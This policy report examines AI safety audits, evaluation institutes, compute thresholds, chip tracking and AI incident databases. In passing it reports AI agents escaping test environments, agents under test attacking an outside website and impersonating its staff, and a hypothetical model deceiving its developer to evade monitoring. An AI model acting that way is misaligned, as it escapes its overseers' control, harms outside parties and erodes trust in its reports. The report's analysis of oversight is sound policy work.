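| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
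| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the promises are voluntary and that the White House announced no means of enforcing them. President Trump called them "morally binding". The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also leaves unclear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be the same for all six companies. If each company writes its own, one with weak standards could pass its audit more easily than one with demanding standards.

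An auditor checks what a company does against a criterion. There will be no agreed criterion until the end of January, so an auditor cannot honestly declare a company's controls adequate or rank the six companies before then. It can still do useful work in those 31 days.

An auditing facility can start by negotiating a contract that gives it access to logs, staff and test environments, and the right to report directly to the board committee. These terms are easier to get before it has found anything embarrassing. It can also list the models that the company is training or using internally and check which controls cover each one. Many failures are gaps in coverage, which it can find without an agreed standard.

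Until technical standards stabilise, auditors can judge a company against its own published safety policy. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York already require leading developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks. If a company's policy promises a certain test before each release, an auditor can check whether the test took place, even if nobody has agreed that it is the right test. Auditors can also start from past incidents. At Anthropic, for example, an auditor could examine the four escapes from test environments and try to reproduce the conditions that allowed them.

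Accountants already have a suitable form for such work, the agreed-upon procedures engagement. The auditor carries out a stated list of checks and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. For example, an auditor might report that staff had isolated 18 of 20 test environments from the internet. Readers could then judge how worrying the other two were.

Once standards exist, the auditor can assess whether the controls would meet them if they worked as designed. To find out whether the controls do work, the auditor has to observe them over time. If that observation starts at the end of January 2027 and lasts six months, the auditor cannot fully answer the question before August. A clean opinion in February would therefore deserve suspicion unless it covered only the design of the controls.

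An auditor should be careful about helping to write the standards. In January it will know more than most people about how the company's controls operate, and the company will want its advice. But an auditor that designs a control and later assesses it is checking its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves such conflicts unresolved because it does not define who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence requires. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent review of their work. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does have this gap, and its signatories could close much of it by agreeing on a few conflict-of-interest rules.

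The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the arrangement more favourably. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. A practical advantage of self-regulation is that six companies can revise a standard much faster than Congress can amend a law. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers an earlier congressional task force's legislative proposals obsolete because the technology has moved on. The drawback is that the companies will write the standard that their own auditors apply.

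### How an audit can make safety worse

A narrow audit can do harm if people mistake it for a thorough one. Desai gives the example of customers who read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system, even though the report leaves out major risks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious weakness. A thorough audit would find the weakness 80% of the time and a narrow audit 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. A clean report from the thorough audit lowers the chance of a hidden weakness from 30% to about 8%, while a clean report from the narrow audit lowers it only to about 26%.

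The narrow audit is mildly useful if nothing else changes. Suppose the company also has an internal review that catches half of all serious weaknesses. The chance that a weakness gets through is 15% with the internal review alone and 12% with both. But if the board cancels the internal review because the audit was clean, the chance rises to 24%, and the company is less safe than before it hired an auditor.

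The same can happen with a model evaluation. A government that hears "the model passed" may not ask which version the laboratory tested, or whether the testers had enough time to draw out its full ability. Testers can reduce the risk by reporting what they left out as prominently as what they found, and by giving their results an expiry date. Some private auditors are moving in this direction. Desai describes a new service, from the American accountants' institute and a certification company, that combines an established examination of security controls with quarterly tests of AI agents.

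The risk of false assurance is a reason to limit what early auditors claim, but only a weak reason to delay hiring them. Ministers and boards have to make decisions before standards stabilise, and without an auditor they would rely on the company's own account. An auditor who reports that two environments are connected to the internet gives them new information, which is useful as long as nobody treats it as a general certificate of safety.

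### Do the skills justify an early start?

The best argument for opening a laboratory early is that people learn to test models mainly by testing them. The British institute discovered how its own agents could get out of control, and rebuilt its procedures, because it was running difficult tests. A new institute could read about that incident and copy the precautions, but it would find it harder to acquire the experience staff need to tell whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a badly written instruction.

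A laboratory set up early may also be ready for a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give AI institutes formal authority to respond to emergencies, in addition to their current advisory role. An institute could not respond well if it first met the developers' engineers during the emergency. But crisis response would need different people and legal powers from an evaluation programme, so being good at testing would not guarantee that an institute could handle a crisis.

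After three years of practice, Britain still has no dependable way to make advanced AI safe. In November 2026 the institute told the prime minister that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It seems fairer to count this warning as part of what the money bought than as evidence that it bought little, since a government without its own experts would have had to rely on the companies or outside campaigners for that judgement. Whether the warning was worth £66 million a year depends on how ministers respond to it.

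Another objection is that once a score affects a company's reputation or its freedom to release a model, its engineers have a reason to train the model on tasks like those in the test. The score can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. A laboratory can keep its tasks secret, but outsiders then cannot check them for errors, as with the unpublished American framework. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample tasks, keep the rest private, and compare results on both. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained it on tasks similar to the published ones.

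Early building can also make a laboratory dependent on the companies it examines. Several senior scientists at Britain's AI Security Institute previously led teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to the institute. Their experience is valuable and hard to gain elsewhere, but the institute needs clear rules about shares in AI companies and future jobs there. OpenAI and Anthropic are also due to provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, alongside £100 million from the government, according to HM Treasury. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their listed value, and the lab's main task is not to judge those companies' models. Still, a government that relies on such gifts may hesitate to offend the donors.

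An evaluation facility's most serious dependence is on AI developers for access to their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Developers may become less willing to help the institute if its findings lead to binding rules, but it is much less useful to the public if it avoids findings that might lead to them.

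Anyone can test models with freely downloadable weights without permission, so a laboratory could still study these if it lost all access to closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The laboratory could therefore study roughly the same level of hacking ability as in closed models, but usually several months late, after the period when a warning would be most useful. It could also learn little about a closed model's safeguards.

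## Monitoring computing power

A testing laboratory usually learns about a new model from its developer. Records of computing power could give a government independent evidence that a company is training one, because the largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can count these chips, and few firms make them. Data and software are much harder to track because people can copy them.

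Two American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In theory, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a company might achieve 40% of that during training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

Computing power has also been a rough guide to a model's ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that for several years developers improved their models mainly by using more computation and data in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Regulators could therefore predict roughly how capable the next models would be and concentrate on the few companies that could afford to train them.

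Oversight of computing power has three layers: reporting duties that start at a compute threshold, records that cloud companies keep about their customers, and features built into the chips. A legislature can correct a badly chosen threshold much more easily than a chip maker can correct hardware it has already sold.

### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold (training operations) | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
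|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The Commission, unless Parliament or the national governments object |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information about new models and report critical incidents; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework | The state legislature |
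| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish safety policies and report incidents | The state legislature |

Exceeding the European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk". A provider can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Officials can therefore make exceptions in both directions without waiting for an amendment. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a clear way to decide which models to examine.

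California's number is harder to correct. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The United States almost had a federal reporting duty as well. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required companies above the thresholds to report the results of their own safety tests and how they protected model weights from theft, according to Winter and Bullock. OpenAI and Anthropic asked the department to handle these reports securely, because a list of each company's defences would itself be a target for theft.

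The proposal was based on Executive Order 14110, which set thresholds that applied only until the Commerce Secretary replaced them. The thresholds were therefore easy to update, but the order was also easy to revoke, and the department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked it. California law imposes a duty that a new governor cannot cancel, but officials cannot update its threshold. A statute that let an agency set the threshold would avoid both problems.

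### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches a tenth of today's level in ln 10 / ln g years. An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need 10²⁵.

| Yearly fall in computation needed (g) | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ |
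|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, and the tenfold fall takes 2.2 years. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives 1.4 to 3.9 years. The estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text, so it may not apply to today's models or to a specific ability such as hacking.

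The falling price of AI is a poor proxy for g. The price of completing a task also drops when chips become cheaper, companies accept lower profits, or they learn to run a finished model more efficiently, and none of this affects the computation needed to train the model.

Even a regulator who knew g exactly would have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise as they build larger models. Suppose g is 3 and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would need to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ to keep covering the same ability, or rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ to keep covering only the largest runs, a 144-fold difference.

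Lawmakers chose compute thresholds partly because, for a time, one number could identify both large developers and models with worrying capabilities. As these groups overlap less, a low threshold covers many small developers with ordinary models, while a high one misses models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers. A regulator can reduce the problem by attaching only light duties to the threshold, such as a short notification, and using tests to decide which models need further oversight. An outdated threshold then does not do much harm, although the tests still need funding.

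### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold was sensible in mid-2024 but more or less obsolete by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model from which it built R1.

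That figure is much smaller than the cost of developing R1. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and left out its earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the later training that turned the base model into R1. Winter and Bullock correctly describe the figure as the cost of one run. It can also reasonably be compared with SB 1047, because the bill priced the computation used to train a model at market rates and ignored salaries and failed experiments.

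SB 1047 would have missed R1 even without its $100 million cost test. The bill also required more than 10²⁶ training operations, and the published size of DeepSeek's base model and training data implies about 3 × 10²⁴. That threshold would have had to be about 97% lower to cover R1. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the cost test would have stayed in the statute. Winter and Bullock are therefore right that the fixed cost test would have obstructed an update, though R1 is better evidence against relying on the size of a training run at all.

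A cost test also goes out of date when chip rental becomes cheaper, even if training methods stay the same. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours on the assumptions above. At $2 an hour it costs $139 million, and SB 1047 would have applied. At $1 an hour the same run costs $69 million and would have fallen outside the bill.

According to Winter and Bullock, lawmakers probably added the cost test to reassure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. SB 53 has the same aim but uses a $500 million revenue test, which does not depend on the price of chips. However, a small, well-funded company with an unusually capable model escapes the heavier duties under this test.

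### Capabilities that a training threshold misses

Caputo wrote in 2025 that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" as developers ran short of good text. He cites an estimate that put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens (short pieces of words), while leading models used around 15 trillion. If developers enlarge a model and its training data in proportion, 20 times the data supports roughly 400 times the computation, so these totals alone did not suggest that pretraining had to stop soon. Caputo acknowledged that researchers disagreed, but reported that companies already seemed to be having difficulty.

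His argument about regulation does not depend on pretraining having stopped working, because a training compute threshold becomes less useful whenever developers have other good ways to improve a model.

Developers can also improve a model's results by spending more computation when it answers. A reasoning model may work through a problem at length before replying, or try several solutions and choose the best. As in the hypothetical hacking test, repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of success without any further training. A training threshold doesn't count this extra computation, although it can count the training that makes such reasoning possible. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's rule refers to "cumulative" computation used for training, which Caputo thinks would have to be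 read very broadly to cover the real source of a reasoning model's abilities.

Regulators could set another threshold for the computing power used to answer users, but it would be difficult to design. A popular chatbot uses a huge amount on millions of easy questions, while a criminal might use much less on one dangerous task. Testing each model with generous computing power seems better, although a model that passes may still become dangerous when users can afford more computing power than the test used.

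Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one, also complicates the use of compute thresholds. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model, and another uses 10²⁴ to train a small one on its answers. The small model may acquire much of the large one's ability while staying a hundred times below the American thresholds. Regulators could count the large model's training as part of the small one's, but that would also cover a hobbyist who trained a weak model on a few thousand chatbot replies. A better rule might do so only when the small model performs nearly as well as the large one, which again requires a test.

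Developers can also combine several models in one agent. The EU's duties apply to models, and Caputo points out that "systems" and "agents" may become more important sources of risk. Winter and Bullock add that it is often unclear whether changing a model creates a new model with separate duties. The Commission can adjust its threshold but cannot regulate companies instead of models, because the AI Act fixes that choice.

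Training spread over many sites weakens a cluster threshold more than a model threshold. The federal proposal's limit of 10²⁰ operations a second applied to machines in a single data centre. Four connected sites with 4 × 10¹⁹ each would have escaped it, even though their combined computing power was 60% above the limit. Model thresholds avoid this gap because they count all the computation in a training run, wherever it takes place. But inspectors will find an unreported run harder to recognise from four medium-sized buildings than from one enormous one. Slow connections between sites make training less efficient, but researchers have reduced this loss with methods that exchange data less often.

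### Records of who rents computing power

Chip owners often rent out their machines, so governments also need records from cloud companies. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, adopted a rule that requires some cloud companies to investigate their customers. The rule was meant to prevent Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips that American law stops them from buying.

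The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to find out whether a customer has direct or indirect owners in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The exporter or the data centre needs a licence if a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these countries will receive a "significant" amount of computing power. The rule applies to advanced chips based on American technology, even when a foreign company owns them.

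The cut-off is 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The limit is far below the scale of a leading training run because the rule is meant to deny computing power to particular users, whatever they intend to do with it. The number of chips needed to reach the limit will fall as chips become faster, and is already about 330 for Nvidia's newer B200s.

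BIS adds together data centres that operate as a unified whole, which deals with the simplest way of splitting a large order. A customer could still rent 3 million points from each of five unconnected companies. Each company would see an order well below the limit, but the total would be 15 million. To detect this, BIS would have to combine the companies' records and recognise that customers with different names had the same owner.

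The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media companies show their users, creates another difficulty. A data centre's operator knows how many chips it has rented out, but may not know which programs run on them. If a customer says it is training a recommender and actually trains a language model, an ownership check will not reveal the lie. Inspecting the program might, but it would also expose the customer's private data and trade secrets.

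BIS put the rule into force on 19 November and is accepting comments until January 2027, so it can still revise the limit. Data centres that already supplied more than the limit have until 17 February to obtain a licence (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). That leaves them little time to trace the ownership of every large customer, and those that rush may keep poor records.

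An earlier American rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, placed a similar duty on Chinese buyers of certain Nvidia chips, including the H200. These buyers had to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The rule relied on buyers to supervise themselves, and it now produces few new records because Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

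Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that Nvidia requires neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. These lists could be very useful to an AI regulator, but Nvidia holds them and can use them to favour some buyers over others. Nvidia has not published the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the lists are.

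None of these records was designed to find dangerous AI models. An American company that rents 50,000 chips in Texas may appear in Nvidia's lists, but BIS's ownership checks do not cover it. Extending the checks to all very large customers would require a different legal purpose and probably a much higher threshold, so that universities and small firms could rent chips without being investigated.

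Cloud companies can keep their records useful as thresholds change by recording the customer and its owner, the type and number of chips, the dates and the connections between sites. Suppose a customer uses 5 million H100-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the threshold is 10²⁵ and the provider records only "below threshold", nobody can reassess the case when the threshold falls to 5 × 10²⁴. A record of the chip-hours lets officials apply the new threshold to old cases, but it also exposes more commercial information if it is stolen.

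### Checking where a chip is

Export controls limit where companies may send advanced chips, but smugglers can move a chip after its first sale. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Measurements from several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

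Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. A well-resourced smuggler may also be able to fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its key and using it to answer from a permitted country. Even a chip's exact location does not show who is using it, since a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia.

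Nvidia introduced a tool of this type, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool, and that their location records would be available for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures from April imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the tool probably covers only about 1% of the world's AI computing power, even if all the chips it covers are recent and powerful.

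Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and did not explain what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The tool relies on signed messages that work only on Nvidia's two latest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It is past the prototype stage, but it cannot cover many of the chips that smugglers have already moved.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free. Customers still have to install it and deal with errors, and a government that relies on it needs staff to investigate suspicious results. If each monthly check wrongly flagged 0.1% of chips, investigators would have 100 false alarms a month with 100,000 chips and 5,000 with 5 million. A check that works well in a trial can therefore create more work than a small agency can handle once the law makes the check compulsory.

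### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that this was the first time Scott had signalled support for the group of chip bills. The measure had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

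The March version of the Chip Security Act from a House committee would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose among several methods, including timed signals and inspections. If the final law has the same deadline and the president signs it in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until December 2027.

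Letting the department choose among methods is sensible while the technology is unsettled, because it could begin with inspections and add signals later. But the March version also requires it to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. This protects manufacturers from having to install something that does not exist. Read literally, the wording would also prevent the department from requiring a better method invented six months later.

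Rehman objects that the inspections would be only "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones or hide chips that should not be there. Surprise visits would fix this more cheaply than new hardware would, if the host country allowed American inspectors to make them.

The semiconductor industry opposed the bill. In March its trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that basic tracking works on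 recent chips, though it does not show that the method can stop a determined smuggler.

Another objection is that tracking could expose sensitive information about lawful owners to competitors and spies, because location records show where a company keeps its computers and how fast it is expanding. Nvidia has not made clear whether BIS will receive any of this data outside an audit. A law could require companies to keep the detailed records themselves and tell the government only when a chip leaves its permitted area, but officials would then have less evidence for checking the companies' reports.

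Tracking can also weaken a chip's security if engineers design it badly. A function that only signs a reply gives an attacker little to exploit, but one that lets an outsider disable the chip could allow an attacker to shut down a data centre. Buyers may not trust the manufacturer to include the first function without the second. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

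If foreign buyers share that suspicion, some will choose chips from countries that do not require tracking. The loss to American companies would be small while Nvidia's chips are far ahead and would grow as rivals catch up. American regulators would also learn less about computing power abroad, because they have no control over chips made entirely without American technology.

### Correcting mistakes in rules, records and hardware

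An agency with the legal power to change a threshold can do so within months, and a discarded threshold leaves no unused equipment behind. But cancelling a rule can take longer than expected. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited most countries to importing 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met strict security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed it only in November 2026. During those 18 months, Morrison Foerster notes, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Changing a threshold causes little disruption only if the agency promptly says what replaces it.

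Cloud records are somewhat harder to correct, because companies cannot recover facts they never recorded. They may also have to renegotiate contracts with customers who agreed to provide less information.

Hardware is the hardest layer to change later. Nvidia can update the software on chips it has already sold, but it cannot add a secure key to a chip that lacks one. If chips stay in service for about five years, a feature missing from chips sold in 2026 may still be missing from computers in use in 2031.

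Older equipment that lacks the required feature is a less serious problem for AI chips than it was for vehicle radios, because AI is growing rapidly. Suppose that chips last five years and annual sales double each year. If every new chip is trackable, 52% of the chips in use will be trackable after one year and 77% after two. With constant sales, the shares would be 20% and 40%. American regulators expected only 27% of vehicles to have radios five years after a mandate began. Unlike a radio, a trackable chip is also useful if no other chip is trackable.

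The argument for starting computing oversight early is therefore strongest for hardware, as long as the early commitment is small. A chip that holds a secret key and can sign messages can support many later rules, because the servers that send the signals, the accuracy required and the frequency of checks can all change without new chips. A dormant function can also serve purposes that the chips' buyers never accepted, so Congress could limit it to confirming a chip's identity and location, and let independent engineers examine the design before manufacturers build it into millions of chips. If attackers learned to extract the keys from one generation of chips, inspectors would have to go back to visiting data centres and counting those chips by hand until their owners replaced them.

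## Databases of AI incidents

Facts missing from an incident database are very hard to add later, but staff can correct its categories much more easily. If they keep the original account of every incident, they can reclassify the whole collection when the old categories stop being useful.

### From an event to a lesson

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children.

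This false alarm was likely to reach a database because reporters write about students being handcuffed. If a guard had checked the same alarm and dismissed it, it would probably have left no public record. A database that accepts only incidents that caused harm therefore includes only the false alarms that ended badly, and nobody can use it to work out how often the detector is wrong.

The coders then classified the incident using the study's schema, which allows one harm to the child, one harm to wider society and one primary cause. They chose loss of rights and freedoms, erosion of due process, and a failure of reliability. Jiao and colleagues also mention that no human confirmed the alarm before the armed response, but their totals count only primary causes. Anyone who searches those totals for incidents that a human check might have prevented will miss this one. They might conclude that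 schools need a better detector, although Jiao and colleagues consider the detector's error ordinary and blame the procedure around it for the incident's severity.

What a database stores matters if new facts about an incident emerge. Suppose staff later learned that somebody did check the alarm, but the message never reached the police. If they had kept the original reports, they could add the new one and correct the recorded cause. With only the codes, they could not tell which other cases had the same problem.

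An analyst would then compare the case with other false alarms, and the result would have to reach other schools that use similar detectors. The public AI Incident Database offers "risk checklists" that let users look up past incidents involving systems with similar purposes. Feedback between governments is less developed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when one country should alert others.

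A single field can also determine who appears in the record. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents mainly covers harm to users, while the OECD's format covers wider groups, such as children. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nude images. A database that counted only harmed users would leave out all of these girls, because they had never used the app.

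### Why a late start costs more

An incident database that opens a year late depends on what other people happened to save, while a laboratory that opens a year late can still test last year's models if the developers have kept them. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some facts are "irretrievably lost". A company may have logged too little or deleted its logs, and a customer may have altered the system in ways the developer never saw.

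Some older incidents can be recovered from press archives. The AI Incident Database added 109 numbered incidents between February and April 2026, including older events its editor found by searching news from south-eastern Europe (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). But news stories rarely give technical details. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that existing databases lack even version numbers. A later researcher can often learn that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 2024, but not which version gave it or which safeguards were active.

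In real options theory, waiting is valuable when information arrives anyway, but much of the information about AI incidents disappears during the wait. A government could start small, with a form for recording a plain account of the incident, the dates, the product and version, and who was affected. It could also require the company to preserve its logs. These records would remain useful even if the categories changed, so staff can add categories once they know what they want to compare.

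Keeping everything puts people's privacy at risk, because logs and narratives can contain intimate conversations or medical details. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. A leak is as irreversible as a missing record, so the agency should restrict access to the full text and delete personal details that no investigation could need.

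### What counts as an incident

The main collections differ in who supplies the reports and in what they accept.

| System | Source of reports | What it covers | Records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles, checked by human editors | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | About 1,800 incidents by mid-November 2026 | Events the press missed; uneven searching |
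| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor | Software that groups and classifies news articles | Actual harm, with possible future harm listed separately as "hazards" | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | Duplicates; articles about general trends |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | No duty to publish | Near misses; systems outside the high-risk group |
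| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, and the public | Catastrophic harm, some thefts of model weights, some losses of control, some deception by a model | Individual reports exempt from the public records law | Ordinary harm; smaller developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | California's definition | None before 2027 | Much the same as California's |

The figure for the AI Incident Database is approximate because it comes from the highest incident number on the database's website, which was 1828. The OECD total changes as its software reprocesses the news.

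In 2025 the OECD also published a common form for reporting AI incidents, separate from its monitor. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that governments can adopt while keeping their own laws. The European Commission has said it wants its reporting rules to align with both the monitor and the form.

Under Article 73, a provider must notify the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, according to the law firm Freshfields. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone may have died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that providers may submit an incomplete report first. Because legislators have postponed the main high-risk duties, providers may send few reports before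 December 2027.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. The report must describe the incident and give its date, and the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to the Department of Financial Services, which may accept a federal reporting standard instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The governor's announcement of the law in December 2025 gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

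The definitions can give completely different results for the same event. In October 2026, during tests by a company called Trajectory Labs, AI agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The table shows how each system would probably treat this event and two others. The only known decision in the table is the AI Incident Database's entry for the Epoch case.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | Article 73 | SB 53 and RAISE |
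|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police handcuff a student after a false alarm | Incident | Incident | Perhaps, if it happened in the EU | Not reportable |
| Agents under test try to break into an outsider's website | Incident | Hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| In normal use, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which greatly raises catastrophic risk | Near harm | Hazard | Not reportable | Reportable |

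California's clause on deception is unusual because it requires a report before anyone is hurt. An earlier version of New York's law tied safety incidents to critical harm thresholds of 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The final version uses California's definition.

Database editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. An editor could reasonably record this as one incident or thousands. The start date is unclear because nobody knows exactly when officials introduced the faulty parts of the system. The end date is also unclear, because some families lost their children to foster care.

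### Counting the same harm in different ways

These choices can change a total greatly. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. The original count was higher partly because the monitor's software groups articles over a four-day window, so a court hearing months after a death can become a new incident.

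The AI Incident Database had only 12 matching entries for the same year, but the researchers' software estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Almost all of these instances came from two entries that each described many conversations.

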